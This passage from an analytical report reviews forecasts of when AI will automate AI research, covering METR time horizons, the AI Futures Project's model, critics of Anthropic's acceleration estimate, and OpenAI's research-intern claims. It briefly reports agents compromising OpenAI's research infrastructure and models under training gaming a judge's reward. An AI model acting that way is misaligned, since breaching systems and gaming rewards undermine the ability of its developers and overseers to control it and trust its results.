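| August 2025 | about 15% | 45% |
| April 2026 | just under 30% | not given |

In August 2025 Greenblatt expected the horizon to double about every 170 days. At that rate, AI would take four years to reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks. He guessed that it would take about two more years to do all the engineering in AI research, and another three to 18 months to do the rest. Together, these estimates put the full automation of AI research in about 2032 or 2033. To reach month-long tasks by the start of 2028, the horizon would have to double every 96 days, which he gave a 25% chance.

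A reader reasonably asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single disappointing model, GPT-5. According to Cotra, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, at about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, followed two and a half months later. AI therefore probably passed the eight-hour mark only about six months later than Greenblatt had thought plausible. That delay hardly justifies a large change to a forecast for 2029. But he also changed his forecast because even training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had not brought very large jumps.

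By April 2026 Greenblatt had reversed the change. He wrote for Redwood Research that several models in a row had exceeded his expectations. Agents had also completed projects that would take people months or years, including a C compiler written almost entirely by Claude. These projects needed few new ideas, and their results were easy to check automatically. For such tasks, he tentatively put the 50% time horizon between one month and several years, at least 20 times METR's figure for its own tasks. He had expected it to be only about four times METR's figure.

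He realised that easy checking helps both in training, when developers can use it to reward the model, and afterwards, when the model can write tests and improve its solution until they pass. Mistakes do little harm if the model can find and fix them, so past a certain point, each doubling of the time horizon might be easier than the last.

In Greenblatt's own trials, agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on two very large software projects, though the code was poor. They did much worse on an AI research problem that others had already worked on intensively, making as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to just over a week. Their main weakness was finding good ideas and choosing between them. Greenblatt thought that this kind of judgment was improving much more slowly than other skills and transferred poorly between fields. This supports Ord's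 suggestion about breadth and explains why Greenblatt still put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 below one in three.

### Karpathy and Sutskever in late 2025

Two researchers gave longer forecasts in the months after GPT-5, both in interviews with Dwarkesh Patel. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's AI work, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought that agents lacked several abilities they would need to work like employees, including continuing to learn and using a computer reliably. He harshly criticized reinforcement learning because it rewards the mistaken steps in a successful attempt along with the useful ones, though he considered earlier methods worse. Using a second model to judge each step might help, but a model under training soon learns to produce nonsense that the judge rates highly.

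Karpathy also called the agents of the time "slop". Wiblin recounts that two months later, after trying newer ones, Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin describes this as a complete reversal. Karpathy did reverse his view of coding agents, but the quoted statement gives no new date for AGI.

Wiblin knew of no progress in those two months on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. He thought the best explanation was that developers had scaled up models and reinforcement learning again, and agents had become reliable enough to be worth using. Karpathy's obstacles therefore did not stop agents from doing useful work in programming, where feedback is unusually plentiful, though they may still matter in jobs with little feedback.

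Ilya Sutskever had taken near-term AGI seriously in 2018. In November 2025, when he was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence, he told Patel that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. He expected a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, in five to 20 years (between 2030 and 2045).

His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people do. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at contests with one who practises for 100 hours, does well, and is likely to have the better career. He thought models resembled the first student because companies choose training tasks with benchmarks in mind. He suggested that with a better estimate of value, the quantity that the tic-tac-toe program stores for each position, a model could detect that an approach was failing long before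 the attempt ended. This would also give the model more information than a pass-or-fail reward does.

Sutskever's range had not begun by December 2026, so its dates remain untested. The evidence on his complaint about generalisation is mixed. During 2026 models learned to play unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 very well, which counts against an extreme version of the complaint. But in Greenblatt's experience they show poor judgment outside heavily trained fields, which fits it closely.

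### Patel's change of mind

Patel was at first sceptical of short timelines. In his June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he called continual learning "a huge bottleneck". He argued that employees are valuable mostly because they build up context, notice their own failures and improve over months, whereas a language model begins each session much as it began the last. Similarly, nobody would learn the saxophone if each student were sent away after playing one note and the next were given a written account of what went wrong. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

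According to Limitless Podcast, he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 in an interview that July. If both figures describe the same event, he assigned only ten percentage points of that 60% to the eight years after 2032. That would fit Todd's view that progress will slow when spending can no longer grow quickly.

In December 2025 Patel criticized reinforcement learning by pointing out that companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use particular programs, such as web browsers and spreadsheets. He argued that if models would soon learn such skills on the job, this was a waste of money, and if they would not, AGI was not close. The first half of this argument is weak, because a company might earn a lot from such a skill in the year or two before models could learn it on the job.

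Eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected superintelligence by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. He thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months. He wrote that earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

Patel later changed his view of how much on-the-job learning matters for AI research. He still says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that models lack basic learning abilities, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. But he now thinks that AI can automate AI research without those abilities. Automated researchers would then make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and the missing abilities would follow.

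AI's progress in mathematics persuaded him that this was possible. Models had gone from adding four-digit numbers unreliably in 2023 to solving the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. Ord had objected that there was little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved a famous problem without being able to do either. He thinks this limitation matters even less in AI research, because mathematicians mainly want to understand things, while an AI company is satisfied if a new recipe trains a better model. Much of the work is trying many combinations of known ideas. An AI researcher he knows thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier this way.

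He also cites Anthropic's report that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

Cindy Wu objected in a response to the essay that most of the difficulty is finding a measure of progress that models cannot game. Patel answered that good measures exist. The simplest is how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Others are how fast it masters a new video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added, citing a study he helped fund, that progress in pretraining since 2019 had come more from better data than from better designs. Machine learning researchers make most of those data improvements by filtering text and generating more of it, so he expects automated researchers to be able to do the same.

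Patel is right that AI research has better measures than most work. But the video game example shows why Wu's objection is still a problem. GPT-6 Astra learned most ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer actions than people needed, yet Patel still thinks models lack the ability to learn a job. A measure can be hard to cheat and still reward something narrower than the ability it stands for. Many of the measures are also expensive. Greenblatt's agents did best when checking was cheap, and he noted in April that most AI research requires either expensive experiments or good judgment. He thought that, at the rate of progress then, AI would need several more years to match the best experts' judgment. Patel's dates therefore depend on small, cheap experiments showing well enough what works in large models, or on AI's judgment improving much faster than it had by the spring.

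Some well-informed people still expect a much longer wait. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds practice environments for reinforcement learning, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. But he gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, and control robots to fold laundry at about human speed. Many of those games take people dozens of hours, so beating games too new to have online guides would be a reasonable test of the slower learning that Patel says models lack.

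## The AI Futures Project's forecasts and their critics

Patel and Erdil both take the automation of AI research seriously, but they disagree about how soon it will happen and how much else it will lead to. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, has built a model to calculate when it will happen. In November 2026 the group moved its forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to 2027, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Critics doubt that AI caused most of this acceleration, or that automating AI research would soon produce AI better than people at everything else.

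### How METR measures a time horizon

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then runs AI models on the same tasks. For each model it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is eight hours and β is 1. The model should then complete 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon, which METR also publishes, is therefore two hours. The model itself may finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

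In March 2025 the best model's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months by November 2026. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

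If AI can complete half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours, that task length must double about 6.2 times (log₂(2,000 ÷ 27)) to reach a working year, or about 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Wait from November 2026 | One-year tasks at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 22 months | about October 2028 |
| 5 months | 31 months | mid 2029 |
| 7 months | 43 months | mid 2030 |

The doublings may also get faster. If the next one takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last, AI reaches one-year tasks in spring 2028. All the doublings together take 3.6 ÷ 0.1 = 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. An infinite horizon would mean only that AI succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length. The AI Futures Project thinks the trend must eventually accelerate like this, because it expects AI to outperform people at tasks of every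 length.

### Problems with extending the trend

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's main set, which it enlarged in January, took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Some of the human times are also guesses, because nobody completed the task. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or only about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger human testers worked on the harder tasks, which remains untested.

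Increasing the time horizon by a given factor is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. The finding is more of a problem for measuring past progress than for extending the current trend, because the best models' horizons passed 30 minutes some time ago.

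The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, written soon after METR's January update, argued that growth in time horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing spending. Ord had similarly argued that the cheap gains from reinforcement learning would run out quickly. A 3.6-month doubling time is still a tenfold increase per year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

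A bigger question is how much success on METR's tasks reveals about ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projected 80% horizons with OpenAI and Google data on their agents' performance inside the companies. The projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. In April, Redwood Research had estimated only a two- or threefold gap between METR's tasks and randomly chosen tasks at AI companies. Naam's method may explain part of the difference, because he used horizons estimated from general benchmark scores rather than METR's direct measurements.

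If performance on real work is improving as fast as METR's results, even a 33-fold gap amounts to only about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. Naam argues that it is improving more slowly, so the gap is growing. If he is right, when AI can do year-long tasks on METR's tests could be a very poor guide to when it can replace a programmer.

### *AI 2027* and its grades

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described one possible scenario, in which AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and the resulting burst of research produces superintelligence by the end of that year. They included many numbers so that people could later check the scenario.

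In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario's predictions for the first year. They calculated that progress across all the measures combined was about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

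The grade for time horizons depends on the prediction used. Progress was 4% faster than in a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but a third slower than on the curve it had published with the scenario, and that curve contained an error. By July, further data had raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August the group estimated 70–90%.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The group's own estimate of how much AI speeds up research was only 17% of what it had predicted. This was a good objection in February, because the scenario's 2027 events all follow from that speed-up. Lifland and Kokotajlo had themselves reported that the speed-up was behind, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Yet in November they used the same measure to conclude that the world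 was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's contribution grew very quickly in 2026 or at least one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

### Three stages of automation

The group's current model dates from December 2025, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains it in three stages.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC). The original version started from METR's time-horizon trend and guessed what horizon an AC would need. It then adjusted the trend because the supply of money, chips and people cannot keep growing at the same rate, AI increasingly helps to build its successors, and each doubling of the horizon may be easier than the last.

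The second stage runs from an AC to a SAR. A company with an AC can carry out experiments faster, but people still have to choose the experiments and learn from them. The AI Futures Project calls this skill research taste, and a SAR has as much of it as the best human researcher. The length of the stage depends on how much taste AI already has when coding is automated, how quickly its taste improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows research. Research taste is difficult to train by reinforcement learning, because a well-chosen experiment may produce useful results only after weeks of expensive work.

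In the third stage, AI researchers improve AI without human help. Better research taste gets more progress out of each experiment, but the remaining ideas become harder to find. If the gains from taste are the stronger effect, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last, even with no extra computers. Otherwise, the burst of progress fades until the company gets more computing power. In the group's simulations, the time from a SAR to superintelligence ranges from months to much longer. The group calls the model's conversion of skill at AI research into general ability "very rough".

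In August 2026 the group added a second way of dating the AC, which it now prefers. Lifland and colleagues define coding uplift as the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, so an uplift of 1 means no help at all. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the uplift of an AC at 20 and the doubling time at five months. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

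log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months,

and gives May 2028. With a 3.5-month doubling time, which the group got by adjusting the results of Anthropic's staff surveys, the same sum gives November 2027.

The starting value is hard to measure. The geometric mean of the answers in Anthropic's April survey was 4, but METR had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its study was biased downward because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The group also extrapolated from AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, although each depends on a guess about the level at which programmers become unnecessary.

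### How the dates moved

| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | most likely year 2027, median 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder, a forerunner of the AC | median 2030 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AC | median late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | AC | median mid 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | median mid 2028 |
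| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | median mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | median November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | AC | median January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | AC | median January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | SAR | likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

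News reports that give 2034 as Kokotajlo's current date are out of date.

In December 2025 the group moved its dates later, mostly because it had changed its model and partly because of events. The new version assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding, which put the AC three to five years later than in the model behind *AI 2027*. Lifland's median was later than his model's because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found, and because it did not account for a shortage of training data. Kokotajlo felt that the AC could not be more than five years away, but he mostly trusted the model over this intuition.

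By April, progress had been faster than the AI Futures Project expected. The group explained that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one. On a simple exponential trend, the lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, which shortens the forecast by about six months. The shorter doubling time has a larger effect, about 15 months, because it saves a month and a half on each of roughly ten remaining doublings.

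The August forecasts were also very wide. Lifland gave the AC a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. In the model, a SAR normally comes after an AC, so his November view that a SAR was likely in 2027 moved his forecast more than two years earlier in under three months.

### Twice as fast, mostly because of AI

The November change began with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March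 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR rounded this to about twice as fast for well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

The result depends on which models METR counts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Either the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The unreleased models matter as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI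 systems.)

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues turned the two estimates into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. This is about what one gets if the causes multiply:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 from AI, and 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 from everything else.

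Together they make 2. If the total is only 1.4, the same calculation gives AI a factor of about 1.3. The estimate of how much AI has sped up progress is therefore 70% or 30%, depending on which companies are included.

Outsiders cannot check METR's 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says that it could freely share its broadest conclusions and that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways. METR had good access and took no payment from Anthropic, so its judgment deserves more weight than an outsider's guess from public benchmarks, but other researchers cannot check the reasoning they have not seen for mistakes.

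Anthropic also told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The threshold is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR, where Cotra now works, assessed the company without her involvement in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

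### Why 1.7 was such a surprise

Less than three months earlier, the probability of an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. A simple calculation, which Cotra ran in reverse, shows why the probability was so low.

AI improves through more training computation and better software (algorithms and designs). If the two contribute equally to progress and training computation keeps growing at its usual rate, doubling overall progress requires software to improve three times as fast. Better software requires both researchers and computation for experiments. If these matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of the researchers' speed, so researchers must work nine times as fast. Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten because faster research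 uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Kokotajlo's August estimate was that AI made coding twice as fast. Even if it had doubled the speed of all research work, software would have improved only about 1.4 (√2) times as fast, and overall progress would have been 1.2 times as fast. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, researchers would have to work almost six times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Either the speedup grew hugely in three months, or the August estimate was much too low.

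Informal polls at Anthropic seem to support a very large speed-up. In October, staff reported that the latest model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is much better than having ten times as many colleagues, since large teams waste time on coordination. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for their forecasting model's mistake but didn't settle on one. They had made the model more cautious about early speed-ups only the previous December, and that change had pushed their forecast dates back by years.

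### Six ways to date a SAR

Lifland and colleagues did not rely on a single calculation in November.

| Method | When it dates a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | mid 2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
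| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations in the main model that match METR's estimate | about February 2027 |

Most of these are extrapolations and leave out any further acceleration from automation, so they may be too cautious. The second depends on self-reports, which may be exaggerated.

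The last method uses the main model, which runs thousands of simulated futures with different assumptions about, for example, the value of computing power and how fast taste improves. The group kept the futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 and looked at when a SAR arrived. In the middle case, AI already had the taste of a typical human researcher by September. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the SAR arrival date moved later, because many of the remaining futures had slower growth.

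This filtering is reasonable if METR's estimate is right and the model's structure is sound. But fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's simulated futures had passed the test in advance, so the ones that remain are unusual. That Kokotajlo thought the measurement so unlikely is also some evidence that it is too high. The filter can correct only the model's assumptions, so an error in METR's estimate would carry over into the forecast date. Direct tests of research taste give mixed results, and they would be a useful check on the assumption that AI already matches a typical researcher.

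The six dates are close together, but they are based on much of the same evidence. Most rely on Anthropic's index, its staff's reports or METR's reading of them. If Anthropic's figures are misleading, most of the dates will be too early. Their agreement therefore supports 2027 much less strongly than agreement among six independent methods would.

### Was it really AI?

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but about two weeks later he changed his mind. His most important technical objection, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), is that computation for experiments could explain much of the acceleration. METR had ruled out training computation, which is a separate quantity. A model by Ryan Greenblatt implies that if computation for experiments had grown to twice its usual level, progress would have been 1.24 times as fast without any extra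 help from AI.

In the multiplying sense used above, 1.24 is about 31% of a doubling (log 1.24 ÷ log 2), which would exceed the 20% that METR left for all other causes. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers suddenly test ideas faster should want to give them more computers. This is a strong objection, but credit is hard to assign. If Anthropic bought more computation for experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was indirectly responsible for some of that 1.24. This indirect effect depends on buying more chips each year, though, so it could not keep accelerating as easily as the software improvements in the group's model.

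Tadepalli also finds the staff's figures implausible, which came from emoji reactions to informal polls on the messaging service Slack. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than lose its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, their answers implied that AI made them only about 1.3 times as fast.

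The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI's question compared its best models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, while Anthropic's staff were probably comparing AI with having no AI. Still, people tend to remember the tasks where AI saved them a lot of time and forget the work it did not shorten, such as meetings. Tadepalli says he wrote his first review of METR's findings about five times as fast as he could have without AI, but he doubts that AI speeds up all his work that much. If the true uplift is closer to 2 than to 10, AI cannot be responsible for most of a doubling.

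Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. He argues that if having the best internal models gave a company a decisive advantage, Google DeepMind could not have caught up with its rivals as it did in autumn 2026. This is evidence that the leader's advantage is not yet growing too fast for others to match, but it is only weak evidence against a 1.7-fold speed-up, since a company with plenty of chips and good researchers could make up for a rival's speed-up of that size for a while.

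### From better AI research to better everything

Mowshowitz accepts most of the group's reasoning but not its confidence. In November he put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under", and said he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He does not think the evidence is precise enough to make 2027 the expected outcome. When progress speeds up further progress, a small error in the estimated rate of acceleration can move the forecast date by a year or more, and observations of that rate are noisy. He also thinks the report should have changed few minds, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing much the same thing for months, and he had found it strange that others were surprised.

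The group's own numbers make his position easy to defend. Its methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, several of them in the second half of 2027, so a six-month delay would push many of the dates into 2028.

Nathan Lambert rejects a later step. He writes the newsletter Interconnects and led the 2024 project Tülu 3, which popularised the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". He expects AI to bring rapid gains in engineering but not a general superintelligence. On this view, AI could write nearly all of a company's code, run its experiments and make its training much more efficient, and still lack the breadth that TED-AI requires.

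METR's results are compatible with Lambert's view. The index METR used consists of well-specified tasks, the kind on which reinforcement learning works best. Progress on them could double in speed while an AI company's products became little better at running a business or negotiating. Tadepalli makes the same point more generally. METR studied whether AI was speeding up AI research, so its findings should not change the mind of someone who already believed that the difficulty lies in going from a SAR to TED-AI. The AI Futures Project describes this part of its model as very rough, which suggests that it would partly agree.

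Some evidence counts against Lambert's view. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score as well as on those with clear answers. A SAR might also be good at inventing ways to train AI on vague tasks, and Kokotajlo and Patel expect AI to gain the missing abilities this way. Lambert would be right in the long run only if the obstacle were something that better AI research could not easily remove, such as a lack of data about how people do their jobs.

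Ege Erdil, whose median forecast for full automation is 2040, holds a similar view. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu, another founder of Mechanize, argued that calling the coming change an intelligence explosion was like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines mattered a great deal, but farming, transport, trade and law had to change alongside them. Automated researchers would likewise still need more chips, more experiments and more experience from the rest of the economy. Erdil rejects the premise that a large supply of AI researchers can replace these other inputs.

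This objection applies to the group's model at two points. In the second stage, a shortage of computation for experiments limits how much an AC speeds up research, which the group includes but may underestimate. In the third stage, the step to TED-AI may require data that an AI company can collect only by deploying its systems in hospitals, factories and offices for years. Cotra's square-root rule already partly accounts for the shortage of computation. But if researchers and experiments are harder to substitute for each other than the rule implies, a hundredfold increase in AI researchers would produce much less than the tenfold gain it gives.

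METR's findings are some evidence against Erdil on the first point, as METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, and a year is short compared with the period Erdil is talking about.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less about the next two years than their medians suggest. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, and Erdil gives roughly the same event about a 20% chance before 2029. They disagree most about what happens if the explosion does not come soon. If the two events Erdil is forecasting are similar enough to compare, he assigns 20 percentage points to a period of about two years and only 30 to the following eleven or so. He therefore seems to think that either AI research will accelerate quickly by itself or the world will have to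 wait for slower growth in computing power and practical experience. By contrast, Kokotajlo's August forecast gave the AC a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, which left little probability for such a wait.

Erdil's predictions for 2027, about Steam games and laundry-folding robots, are easy to check. If AI still struggles with long, unfamiliar games at the end of 2027, progress will have been slower than even Erdil expected, and Kokotajlo's forecast will look much worse. Success at such games would not settle their disagreement, because both expect AI to improve a lot in 2027. A better test is whether Anthropic or any other leading company still finds its human researchers worth keeping at the end of that year. If none does, the group's forecast of a SAR will have been right. Erdil could still be right about full automation. The next test would be how quickly the automated researchers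 produced AI that was good at other jobs.

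## OpenAI's dates for an automated AI researcher

The AI Futures Project predicts when AI companies will automate their own research. OpenAI has announced goals of building an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says it met the first goal on time. OpenAI's figures and several outside tests show that AI can now do much of the engineering in AI research, but their results conflict on how well it judges which ideas are worth trying.

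### An intern, then a researcher

Sam Altman gave the dates in a livestream on 28 October 2025. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, reported that OpenAI thought it was on course for both systems. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, wrote that the later system would handle entire research projects by itself instead of just answering questions.

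Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in the livestream that models could already do tasks that take people about five hours. He expected them to do much longer ones soon, partly because OpenAI would let them use far more computing power to think. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published the following week, also said that in a few years AI had gone from software tasks that take a person seconds to tasks that take more than an hour. The company expected AI to do tasks that take days or weeks soon, and predicted that it would make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028.

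Like Todd's forecast, this reasoning extends a trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. The trend is a good reason to expect AI to complete longer assignments, but a weaker reason to expect an automated researcher, because a system that could finish a month-long project might still be poor at choosing which projects are worth doing.

### How a target differs from a forecast

A company may set a goal earlier than the date a forecaster would choose from the evidence, because it wants its staff to hurry. Altman wrote after the livestream that OpenAI "may totally fail". He gave no probability for either goal, so missing the March 2028 one would not show that he had misjudged the odds.

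OpenAI can also influence the outcome it is forecasting. By March 2026 it had refocused its whole research operation on the project, according to *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. An outsider forecasting the same outcome in 2025 would have had to guess that OpenAI would do this.

OpenAI can also choose to slow the work. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, which showed early signs of dangerous hacking ability. The computing power used for experiments with models of that class fell by 59% within a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of what was freed. Restricting one model may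 therefore delay research less than the 59% drop suggests. A wider pause could make OpenAI miss its date even without a technical failure.

OpenAI also decides what counts as success. In September 2026 it defined a research intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Readers could have expected more from the account in March, which said, though not in OpenAI's own words, that the intern would run experiments, analyse data and make small discoveries autonomously. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded itself.

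### The September claim

Most of the evidence OpenAI published in September concerned how much its researchers used agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at list prices. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every one that people worked, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that these figures measure how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent's hours count equally whether they lead to a mistake or a discovery.

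Some of the evidence was more directly related to research results. Several teams had held office hours to help colleagues fix broken experiments, and attendance fell during 2026 until one team stopped holding them. Researchers who ran experiments each ran more of them in August than in any month since at least January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown.

According to the same report, people still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

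OpenAI probably met its own definition, which includes human direction but no minimum success rate. Including human direction is reasonable, since human interns need it too. The lack of a minimum success rate is a bigger weakness, because a system that completed one in ten of its three-day tasks, with help, could arguably qualify.

### What agents finished by October

In November OpenAI published estimates of how often agents complete researchers' tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported the figures in the first two rows below. The third row comes from fitting METR's time-horizon curve to those figures, using the geometric midpoint of each task-length band (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

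| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at which agents would succeed half the time | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |

The October curve gives a success rate of about 17% on tasks that take three eight-hour days. This rough extrapolation from two points suggests that agents seldom finish an intern's longer assignments unaided. The curve gives an 80% success rate on tasks that take about 16 minutes. Naam made a separate estimate from OpenAI's data, and his published ratios imply about 12 minutes for the same success rate.

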